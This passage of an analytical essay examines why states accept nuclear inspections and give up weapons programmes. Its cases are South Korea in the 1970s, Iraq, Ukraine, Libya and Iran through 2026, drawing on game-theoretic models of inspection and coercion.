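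Some historians also attributed ratification to a resolution in the US Congress that asked the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, to postpone a loan for a South Korean reactor. They wrote that the resolution passed on 10 March, but Jang found that it had only been introduced. Members introduced the first version on the day Park approved ratification.

Jang's account does not exclude American influence. Park gave his approval three days after Kissinger's instruction, and the ambassador could have spoken to him in between, although she found no record of it. The officials who met in January also considered more than Canada's reactor. They recommended ratifying whether or not the heavy-water project went ahead, and the foreign ministry argued that failing to ratify might make other countries more suspicious of South Korea's nuclear plans. South Korea had reason to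 avoid that suspicion because it hoped to buy reactors from several suppliers.

Access to reactors was an unusual material benefit because it could also help the weapons programme. Canada's reactor would have given South Korea more plutonium and made it less dependent on American fuel. The treaty's offer of technology helps explain why Park signed, but it did not make him comply. He could take the benefit while hoping to avoid its restrictions, and his government did not suspend the weapons programme until December 1976.

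### The French reprocessing plant

South Korea had also agreed to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. The treaty allowed this under safeguards, and Japan, which had not yet ratified it, was buying a much larger plant. American officials wanted South Korea to cancel the purchase. Habib and Lord told Kissinger in their memorandum *Korean Reprocessing* (1975) that the plant could yield enough plutonium for several bombs a year if South Korea broke its safeguards obligations. The South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small for that. The Americans replied that a year of uninterrupted operation would produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki, and he conceded that the point was "devastating".

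Another South Korean official had already offered to let American inspectors into the plant alongside the IAEA's. Myron Kratzer of the State Department had replied that the main concern was having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all, however well safeguards worked. Inspectors can report that a state has seized its plutonium only after it has done so. The United States was therefore asking South Korea, which had already accepted inspections, to also give up a plant that the treaty permitted.

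American diplomats began with both offers and threats. A 1975 memorandum published by the Wilson Center set out a plan to warn Seoul that the plant could jeopardise a loan for Kori II, its second American reactor, and to offer it a share in a future regional reprocessing plant. According to records at the National Security Archive, the financing comprised $132 million in loans and $117 million in credits and guarantees. South Korea refused in September and again in October 1975, and its acting foreign minister called cancellation "impossible". Habib and Lord suspected this was partly a bluff, and on 2 December Kissinger chose to increase the pressure.

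South Korea gave up the French reprocessing plant early in 1976, when it risked losing its other suppliers as well. Canada and the United States had delayed the Canadian reactor agreement because of the plant, and The Korea Times (2008) reports that American officials told Seoul it could have the reactor if it dropped the plant. A French official had told the Americans that France would accept cancellation if someone reimbursed the manufacturer. South Korea had also accepted an American veto over reprocessing fuel from American reactors, which left it little to reprocess.

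The threat to the alliance is harder to date. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* says the United States threatened to rupture the security alliance, especially over South Korea's conduct after 1975. That timing fits the suspension of the weapons programme in December 1976 better than the cancellation of the plant, although the two decisions may have had the same cause. Some records of the talks before the cancellation were still closed when Burr wrote. The threat to the Kori II loan had failed for months, so either it took time to work or Seoul was responding to something stronger.

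### Protection as the reason for the threat's success

A threat to end an alliance is coercive pressure, but it works only on an ally that values the protection. Carrying it out is also dangerous, because an abandoned state has even more reason to want its own bomb. American analysts had first estimated that South Korea could have a bomb by 1980, so if Park had defied the United States in 1976, he might have faced North Korea for several years with neither an ally nor a nuclear weapon. Complying made sense only if he expected the American troops to stay afterward.

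In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, the two White House advisers wrote that the State Department's approach would use America's "special leverage" but risked antagonising South Korea. Burr quotes their complaint that it ignored South Korea's "perceived need for long term nuclear guarantees", which the United States was unable to provide. Lodal and Elliott expected the basic incentives for a weapons programme to remain even if the reprocessing deal fell through.

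Jimmy Carter promised in his 1976 campaign to withdraw all American ground troops and nuclear weapons from South Korea, and in May 1977 he ordered the first withdrawals. By Jang's account, South Korea responded by building up civil nuclear technology that would also reduce the time it would need to build a bomb, though it remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

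Park's government turned towards nuclear weapons twice, each time after an American president had decided to withdraw troops. This is the best evidence from South Korea that protection matters, but it explains why the government wanted weapons more than why it accepted inspections. When Park ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, nobody had offered him any new protection. The existing alliance made it safer for him to accept inspections, and the United States could later threaten to withdraw it.

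Such doubts about American protection have returned. Dalton (2026) writes that past American efforts to stop allies from building nuclear weapons were remarkably effective, but reports that some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing the merits of "friendly" proliferation.

### Comparing many countries

Researchers have used statistics to examine whether other protected states behaved in the same way. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined an analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter also argued in 2014 that security commitments can weaken the motive to seek them.

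The evidence on nuclear aid is less favourable to the treaty's bargain. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation and found that states that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied projects since 1972 in the IAEA's own aid programme, known as technical cooperation. It found that states with more aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The IAEA's aid may therefore make it easier for states to break the treaty whose compliance the agency checks.

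Other researchers dispute this. Hymans (2011) argued that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation (2022)* accepts that energy programmes add technical capacity but finds that political effects tend to offset it, because such programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and give the state more to lose from sanctions. In the case of Kori II, for example, the United States could threaten to withhold a loan only because South Korea wanted the reactor.

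Guarantees and aid don't go to countries at random. Great powers mostly protect states that face serious threats, and those states have the strongest reasons to want a bomb, which would make guarantees look less effective than they are. But a protector may also prefer allies that have already renounced nuclear weapons, which would make guarantees look more effective. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that proliferation also shapes how credible a great power's commitment is. If an ally gets a firmer promise because it has started a weapons programme, the data will show a strong guarantee alongside the programme that caused it.

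The main danger in studying nuclear aid is mistaking a motive for an effect. South Korea chose the plutonium route in 1972 and began talks on Canadian reactors in 1973. A study that counted its nuclear agreements might conclude that cooperation led the country to seek weapons, when its interest in weapons was one reason it sought cooperation. Brown and Kaplow's focus on the fuel cycle does not remove this problem, because a state that wants plutonium will ask for that kind of help. Suppliers introduce the opposite bias when they turn away customers they distrust, as Canada did when it became unwilling to sell South Korea the type of research reactor India had used.

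South Korea also shows why a correlation between alliances and restraint does not establish how alliances work. An ally may give up its weapons programme because it feels safe or because its protector threatens to leave, and either case counts as a success for alliances. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing the journal issue that contains both Bleek and Lorber's article and Brown and Kaplow's, write that this research usually measures whether states explore, pursue, acquire or possess nuclear weapons. None of these outcomes captures whether a state accepts inspections, which South Korea did while it was pursuing weapons.

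### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections can themselves endanger a state. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) starts from the same puzzle as Fearon. Arms races waste resources, so rivals should prefer an agreement that gives each side what it would have obtained from the race. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is fear of cheating. Inspectors with enough access could detect any cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that this access may also show the inspecting side how to win a war. The guerrillas in Rhodesia faced this transparency-security trade-off when they kept their numbers secret.

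In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other can respond with an attack or an arms race. An agreement has to satisfy two conditions. The first is that secret arming must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ δλG − k.

Here δ is the weight the states put on the next period, λ the chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapon, k the cost of that work, and τ the chance that monitoring detects it before it succeeds. R is the value the agreement saves by avoiding conflict, which is also the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward. G is what the other state would gain by being armed instead of caught and punished.

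The second condition concerns what each side could get by abandoning the agreement:

1 + δX + δY − k ≤ V.

X is the value the inspecting state expects from attacking while its rival is open to inspection, and Y is the value the rival expects from shutting out the inspectors and trying to arm. V is the total value the two sides divide, with 1 available in each period. If X + Y is greater than V, no division of V will keep both sides in the agreement. Greater openness raises X, so this condition limits how much inspection a state can safely allow.

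In an invented example, δ is 0.9, so V is 10. Without an agreement, the inspecting state attacks and expects the war to leave it with 6 and its rival with 2, and to destroy the other 2. If the rival obtained the weapon, the rival's position would be worth 7. Each period of secret work reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1 and has a one-in-five chance of success. Satellites and spies alone would detect 10 per cent of unfinished work, too little to deter it. The table shows what inspections could add if the inspecting state's gain in a war equals its rival's loss.

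| Inspecting state's gain in a war per 10 points of added detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the other state can allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | no limit | yes |
| 0.2 | 37% | 66% | yes |
| 0.4 | 51% | 38% | no |

In the last row, inspections that detected 38 per cent of secret work would be safe but too weak, while those that detected 51 per cent would be strong enough but unsafe. Inspections must detect more further down the table because the inspecting state could gain more by attacking, so it must keep more for itself and has less to offer as a reward. Raising the total reward would require more value to share than the agreement saves.

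The first row illustrates the surprising result that an agreement is always possible if inspection reveals only whether a state is complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would see its rival start to arm and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by making one. Kratzer's objection to the French plant does not fit easily with this result, because he opposed the plant even with good inspection and wanted to make cheating slower as well as visible. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves out agreements that restrict civil activity to make military limits easier to check, and a ban on reprocessing is such a restriction.

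### Iraq between the wars

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. UN inspectors were verifying whether Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and went on hiding most of its biological programme afterwards, so the United States insisted on very intrusive inspection. The United States was also supporting coup plotters and other opponents who wanted to overthrow Saddam.

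The access inspectors needed to find weapons work could also help Saddam's enemies reach him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and an inspection could reveal how his guards protected him. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

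American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them in full, and the United States and Iraq would have avoided the war.

That conclusion is more convincing for the later years than for the first half of the 1990s, when Iraq did have programmes to hide. Most of the blocked visits involved the palaces or the security office, which supports the conclusion. But a government hiding weapons would choose the same places, so this pattern is persuasive mainly because nothing turned out to be hidden there. Iraq also had reason to doubt that the United States would allow the sanctions to end while Saddam was in power. If he expected no reward for complying,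 he would have had little to gain even from harmless inspections.

A security guarantee would have addressed Saddam Hussein's fear directly, but the United States, the country best able to provide one, was trying to remove him. Another remedy is a neutral inspector who sees everything but tells the other side only whether the state has complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides must trust the inspector, and in Iraq American intelligence had used the UN team for its own purposes.

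### Inspections that states can live with

Some agreements reduce the trade-off by limiting things that outsiders can observe without entering a country. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because that would have required inspections. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material had become.

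In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to limit what inspectors saw. The Americans first proposed inspecting medium-range missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own weapons plants. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited visits. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also decided by then that inspections might embarrass its generals but would not change the balance of power.

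Such solutions depend on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how cooperation changes when a technology has both civil and military uses. States want to restrict the military uses without giving up the civil ones, and inspectors need more access when the two are hard to tell apart.

Safeguards under the NPT mostly avoid exposing military secrets by concentrating on civil plants, which usually contain few of them. The 2015 agreement with Iran took the same approach. South Korea could offer to admit American inspectors because they would have learned little about its defences from a reprocessing plant. For Park, the danger was giving up a bomb while his enemies were armed and his ally was withdrawing troops. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy therefore does little to explain why he hesitated to ratify, but it helps explain how more than 180 states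 have been able to accept inspections.

### Collusion among the strong

In an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman explain the treaty as collusion among powerful states to keep nuclear weapons from weaker ones. On this view, the exchange of inspections for technology matters less than an understanding among the great powers that each will help restrain its friends as well as its enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union did promote the treaty together, although they agreed on little else during the Cold War.

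Suppliers of nuclear technology face a similar problem. If Canada requires inspections as a condition of selling a reactor and another country will sell one with fewer conditions, Canada loses the sale and the buyer avoids the inspections. In December 1974, Canada's cabinet worried that the United States would be that other country. South Korea had fewer alternatives in 1975 because Canada, France and the United States coordinated their positions. Supplier countries were also negotiating common rules for nuclear exports at the time. In the acceptance rule, such collusion lowers W, the value of refusing, because the reluctant state can no longer get the technology elsewhere. It can also raise the gain from accepting, since the same powers are restraining the state's neighbours.

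Collusion explains the early 1970s less well. Nixon told his officials not to press other governments to sign or ratify the treaty, and France agreed to sell South Korea the reprocessing plant before India's test. The suppliers also treated their customers differently. South Korean officials complained repeatedly that Japan could reprocess while they could not, and the American ambassador reported that this "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". He answered that Japan did not border North Korea. The same rule for all buyers would have been easier for Seoul to accept, but it would have required the United States to confront Japan as well.

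## Ukraine, Libya and Iran after the promises were made

South Korea kept its alliance with the United States when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme. Ukraine, Libya and Iran had no such ally when they made concessions, and had to rely on promises from governments they feared. Ukraine sent its nuclear warheads to Russia in the 1990s. Libya let the United States fly out its bomb-making equipment in 2004, and Iran agreed in 2015 to limits on its nuclear programme and to unusually close inspection. In each case, a government that had made the promises later attacked the state that had relied on them. The three states received different mixes of security promises and material benefits, and only Iran could reverse much of what it had conceded.

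### Fuel for warheads

The break-up of the Soviet Union left some 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal according to Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025). Ukrainian leaders said early on that they would get rid of the warheads, but many politicians grew reluctant as Russians disputed the new border. In July 1993 the Russian parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol.

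In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send every warhead to Russia for dismantling. In return for the uranium in the warheads, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. It would also cancel part of Ukraine's debt for oil and gas. In the first ten months Russia was to deliver 100 tonnes of uranium fuel, and Ukraine at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel deliveries and paid for much of the work of destroying missiles and silos in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *The Budapest Memorandum* (2014) attributes Ukraine's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1994 to active American involvement and more flexibility in releasing this aid.

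Ukraine exchanged warheads for fuel in stages, so neither side had to trust the other with much at a time. Protection could not be exchanged this way, because Ukraine would need it for as long as Russia was its neighbour but had little left to withhold after the last warheads left in June 1996.

### What the three powers promised in Budapest

On 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. They promised to respect its independence and existing borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them alongside a nuclear-armed state. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Russia can veto Security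 Council action, and none of the three promised to defend Ukraine, so the memorandum gave only a security assurance.

Ukraine had asked for guarantees. American officials used that word for their commitment to NATO allies, which could mean going to war, and they would not offer Ukraine such a commitment or ask the Senate to approve one. They therefore insisted on "assurances" in the English text. The French title in the UN's treaty series, reproduced in the National Security Archive's copy of *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994), nevertheless uses *garanties*. The Ukrainian text also differs from the English one, according to the Ukrainian official Serhii Kyslytsya in NV's *Budapest Memorandum was mistranslated into Ukrainian, Kyslytsya said*. People later argued about these differences, but no version specifies troops or weapons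 that anyone would send.

The Encyclopedia of Ukraine mentions another debate, over whether the assurances were legal obligations or only political promises. A clearly binding text would have made Russia's breach clearer, but nobody had agreed to enforce the assurances.

### Whether Ukraine could have used the weapons

How much Ukraine gave up depends on what it could have done with the warheads. Officers in Moscow held the launch codes, and the weapons had locks against unauthorised use. About 1,240 of the warheads were on 176 intercontinental missiles that the Soviet Union had built to reach the United States, and these were poorly suited to nearby targets in Russia. Ukraine had no plant to make weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, no test site, and no factory to make replacements for warhead parts that wear out.

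Ukraine had the weapons and many people who understood them. Its factories had built many Soviet missiles and some of their guidance systems. With enough time, its engineers might have bypassed the locks or put the nuclear material into new bombs. Cruise missiles from the bombers on its airfields would have been more useful against Russia than the intercontinental missiles. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that nuclear weapons were Ukraine's only reliable deterrent against Russian aggression.

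The sceptics have the better case for 1994 but a weaker one for ten years later. Ukraine would have had to get through that decade with a collapsing economy while Russia and the United States both tried to stop it. Russia would also have had a reason to strike before the engineers finished, since its advantage would have been shrinking, as Powell describes. In the acceptance rule, this makes W, the value of refusing, quite low. But the warheads were worth something even to a country that could not fire them, because other governments were willing to pay for their removal.

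### Invasion and the search for a stronger promise

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum, and American and British ministers met Ukraine's in Paris. Russia's foreign minister was in the city but did not attend. President Vladimir Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state and that Russia had promised this state nothing. In February 2022 he ordered a full-scale invasion.

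Russia broke its 1994 pledge not to use force against Ukraine. The United States and Britain went beyond their own 1994 promises by imposing sanctions on Russia and later sending Ukraine large amounts of weapons. Russia could not take back the fuel and debt relief that had given Ukraine a reason to disarm, but those benefits gave Russia no reason to leave Ukraine alone afterwards.

Ukraine now wants a firmer guarantee. In December 2025, American officials offered it an "Article 5-like" arrangement, a reference to the NATO treaty clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Global News' *Ukraine peace talks see agreements on security guarantees, EU membership* (2025) adds that the officials planned to seek Senate approval, and that European leaders proposed a multinational force inside Ukraine. By November 2026, American negotiators had privately ruled out sending troops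 or setting up bases there, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had seen nothing on paper about who would respond to another attack, or how.

Officials have therefore moved from "assurances" to "guarantees" without yet agreeing on what a guarantor would do. *US, EU declare need for reliable security guarantees for Ukraine* (Report, 2026) quotes a joint American, Ukrainian and European declaration, made in Abu Dhabi on 10 November, that calls for "credible" guarantees. NATO's Article 5 lets each ally decide what action to take, but the alliance also has American troops stationed in Europe and plans for using them. Without similar troops or plans, an "Article 5-like" promise might add little to the one made in Budapest.

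Russia refuses to accept soldiers from NATO countries in Ukraine. As the Kyiv Independent points out, guarantees strong enough for Ukraine may be the ones Russia rejects. Ukraine's alternative is to depend less on promises. It wants partners to pay for an army of 800,000 for at least ten years, according to UA.News' *Negotiations in Abu Dhabi*. The money would be a material benefit, but it would buy protection that Ukraine controlled. If the partners stopped paying after five years, Ukraine would keep the weapons and training it had already bought, though it might struggle to pay the soldiers.

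### The assurance dilemma

A government that threatens another has to persuade it that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will prevent it. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the conflict between these two tasks the "assurance dilemma". In the book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, he explains that the steps a government takes to make its threat more believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. A state that expects new demands or punishment even after it complies has little reason to comply.

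A simple inequality shows how this works. Suppose that giving in costs a state C and that punishment would cost it P. It puts the chance of punishment at t if it defies and at q if it complies. It gives in if

(t − q)P > C.

In an invented example, a state loses 35 by complying (C), and the punishment is 100 (P). Under a moderate threat, the chance of punishment is 0.5 if the state defies (t) and 0.1 if it complies (q). Complying reduces the expected punishment by 40, which is more than 35, so the state gives in. The stronger side then sends bombers to the region and talks about regime change. This raises t to 0.8, but the state now suspects that it will be attacked even if it complies, so q rises to 0.5. Complying now reduces the expected punishment by only 30, so the state refuses. Doubling the punishment to 200 would make it give in again, but if t and q were equal, no punishment would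 be large enough. In the acceptance rule, such threats lower W, but they also lower p, the chance that the other side keeps its word.

Pauly describes several ways a target comes to expect punishment whatever it does. Its opponents may have tied several demands to the same penalty. South Africa's white government refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if it gave way on nuclear weapons. A second opponent may also attack on its own, whatever the first has promised. Or the concession may reveal something that leads to further demands. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein consistently admitted only what he thought his opponents already knew about Iraq's weapons.

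Each problem has a partial remedy. The stronger side can attach a separate penalty to each demand, restrain or buy off anyone who might spoil the deal, and show the target how much it already knows. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly adds that sanctions relief should be harder to promise credibly than military restraint. Sanctions are usually in force during the talks, so the side that imposed them has to act to lift them, but it can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing. Between 2009 and 2019, the US Treasury's sanctions office added twice as many names to its lists as it removed.

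### Libya's weapons and Qaddafi's fear of attack

In March 2003, as the United States and Britain prepared to invade Iraq, Libya began secret talks with them about its own weapons. It had bought uranium-enrichment centrifuges and a bomb design from a black market run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. On 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. American aircraft flew the most sensitive nuclear equipment to the United States within weeks, and IAEA inspectors examined what was left.

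Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, suspected throughout the talks that the two governments meant to disarm him and then attack. According to Pauly, they spent months persuading him otherwise. They kept officials who might wreck the deal away from it. They also showed the Libyans intelligence from inside Khan's network, so that Qaddafi would know that an honest declaration would reveal little the two governments didn't already know.

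The United States rewarded Libya in stages. It ended most of its trade sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The UN had lifted its own sanctions in September 2003, before the weapons decision, after Libya accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. That relief rewarded a separate concession, but it probably helped the weapons talks by showing Qaddafi that meeting a demand could end a penalty.

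However, nobody promised to defend Qaddafi, and a democratic government could hardly have promised to protect a dictator from his own people. When his forces attacked an uprising in 2011, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. American, British and French aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him in October. Pauly counts this as a breach of the assurance Washington and London gave in 2003. The two governments could answer that their deal was about weapons and did not permit him to attack civilians. A ruler deciding whether to disarm will probably care more about Qaddafi's death than about that distinction.

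The benefits lasted until the two governments' interests changed. Both governments froze Libyan assets within weeks of the uprising, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions. Libya could not restart its nuclear programme, because the most important equipment had been in the United States for seven years. Libya may not have lost much protection by giving up the programme, since most of the centrifuges were still in crates in 2003 and it might not have had a bomb by 2011.

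North Korea's government drew a harsher lesson from Libya. After President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean state media replied that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then "swallowed it up by force". But Iran made its own deal four years after Qaddafi's death, so the broken promise to Libya did not rule out later deals.

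### The nuclear deal with Iran

Iran reached its agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, well below the roughly 90 per cent used in bombs, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It sent most of its stock to Russia, put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete.

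The inspection terms went beyond ordinary safeguards. Iran agreed to apply an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more sites. The Arms Control Association's *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran for 2025* says the agency could monitor every aspect of uranium enrichment, with continuous surveillance of some activities. Inspectors also watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which would have made it harder for Iran to equip a secret plant.

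In return, the other governments lifted UN and European nuclear sanctions and American penalties on foreign companies that bought Iranian oil or dealt with Iran's banks. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad, but the United States kept most of its own trade embargo. Any party could bring back the UN sanctions through a procedure called snapback, which no veto could block. This gave the other powers an easy way to withdraw UN relief if Iran broke the terms, but Iran had nothing comparable to use against them.

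Pauly argues that Iran accepted the nuclear agreement because President Obama's administration had addressed Iran's fear of being punished even if it complied. American negotiators separated the nuclear sanctions from those over Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and legislation limited Congress's ability to interfere with sanctions relief. Israel, which had not joined the talks and might have attacked Iran, decided not to. But the Senate never ratified the agreement, so the next president could leave it on his own authority.

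The IAEA's quarterly reports showed Iran keeping within the limits, except that it twice had slightly more than the agreed 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Iran shipped the excess abroad. President Trump still withdrew on 8 May 2018 and brought back the sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands, which covered the missiles and the armed groups. Iran had met the old demands and now faced new ones that recombined issues Obama's negotiators had separated.

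Iran waited a year, then from 8 May 2019 stopped carrying out its commitments "on a step-by-step basis" (IAEA, quoted in Ford 2025). In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so further enrichment could have given Iran enough for about ten.

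### The attacks on Iran and the loss of inspections

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iran that day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Inspectors have still not seen the plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is.

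The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their own safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume, but later that month Britain, France and Germany used snapback to restore UN sanctions. By then Iran had broken many of the deal's terms, but from its point of view it had lost American sanctions relief and then UN relief. It ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. The resolution may have been a pretext, since the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

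In February 2026, Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva, with the IAEA's director general advising on verification. The second meeting was on 26 February, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Whatever their reasons, the timing made it harder for Iran to believe that negotiating would keep it safe.

The two countries signed a 14-point memorandum in June to end the war. American officials said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back, which Vice-President J.D. Vance called a first step towards permanently ending an Iranian weapons programme (AFP, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). Within two days, Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026) reported in *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal* that, according to the diplomat, Iran would not allow the inspections until a final deal was reached.

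Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, with 23 votes in favour (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). In a November report seen by AFP, the agency urges Iran to let inspectors back gradually (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency still cannot rule out that nuclear material has been diverted. At the end of November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

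Western governments reject this. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) cites the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out. But Iran says it is worried about security. An inspector who confirms where the uranium is may unintentionally give Iran's enemies a target. This transparency-security trade-off also gives a government with something to hide an excuse to refuse inspections. As in Iraq, outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the government fears an attack or is hiding something. The IAEA can promise to guard its information, but it cannot prevent an air attack.

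### Whether pressure explains the concessions

Another explanation is that fear drove these bargains. Libya opened talks in the month the United States invaded Iraq. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya announced its decision to disarm six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. On this view, Qaddafi disarmed because he expected to be the next target, and the promises of relief only made disarming easier.

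Pauly replies that Qaddafi responded to each increase in the threat by asking for assurances rather than simply giving in. This is a good argument against the claim that threats were enough, but he might not have asked for anything if he had not been frightened. Nobody knows what happened to Libya's government archives after 2011, so the evidence comes largely from American and British participants, who have an interest in showing that their diplomacy mattered. Some American officials also recalled Libyan envoys bringing up unconventional weapons in 1999. If they are right, Qaddafi was interested in a bargain well before the invasion of Iraq, although his purchases from Khan continued.

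Iran is the best case for the pressure argument. In 2003, after the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq, Iran cut back its work on nuclear weapons without having received any assurance. Pauly accepts that a severe enough threat caused this, but notes that the concession was partial and that Iran moved the work into forms it could more easily deny. This fits the inequality, in which a larger P makes up for a weak assurance.

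The 2015 deal is harder to explain by military threats, because Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli attack seemed to have passed. Sanctions are a more likely explanation. Restrictions on oil and banking had cut Iran's oil exports by about half since 2011 and were still in force when Iran signed. Obama had also dropped the demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, which made Iran's concession smaller. P had therefore risen while C and probably q had fallen, so we cannot tell from this case which change mattered most.

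After 2018, Iran faced pressure without much assurance. Trump's sanctions were severe, but Iran enriched more uranium and to a higher level. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 damaged many of its nuclear plants but also ended most inspections. The war may have made Iran more willing to sign the memorandum of June 2026, but Iran has not yet reopened its main nuclear sites.

### Concessions that a state can take back

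A concession is reversible if the state can undo it and bear the consequences when the other side breaks its promise, and irreversible if the state has lost the means to undo it.

| State | Promise that failed | How long it held | What the state could take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Russia's pledge not to use force | 19 years | nothing, since Russia had taken the warheads |
| Libya | an implied promise not to overthrow Qaddafi | 7 years | almost nothing, since the main equipment was abroad |
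| Iran | American sanctions relief | 2 years | most of its enrichment programme |

A concession is safer when the actor can undo it. The actor in the earlier example, with 10 to gain and 100 to lose, had to be about 91 per cent sure that the other side would comply. If it could undo enough of the concession to cut the loss to 30, it would need to be only 75 per cent sure. Iran had kept its centrifuges and scientists, so it could risk signing an agreement that the next American president might abandon.

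But the other side has reason to offer less for a concession that can be reversed. Trump's complaint that the limits on Iran would expire was partly about reversibility. Taking a concession back can also be dangerous. Iran needed years to build up its stock of enriched uranium, and inspectors reported much of the increase as it happened. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran first treated its ability to approach a bomb as leverage, but that as its security worsened in 2024, the programme became a vulnerability that invited attack instead of deterring it. Iran could enrich more uranium when it lost sanctions relief, but this did not protect it from being bombed.

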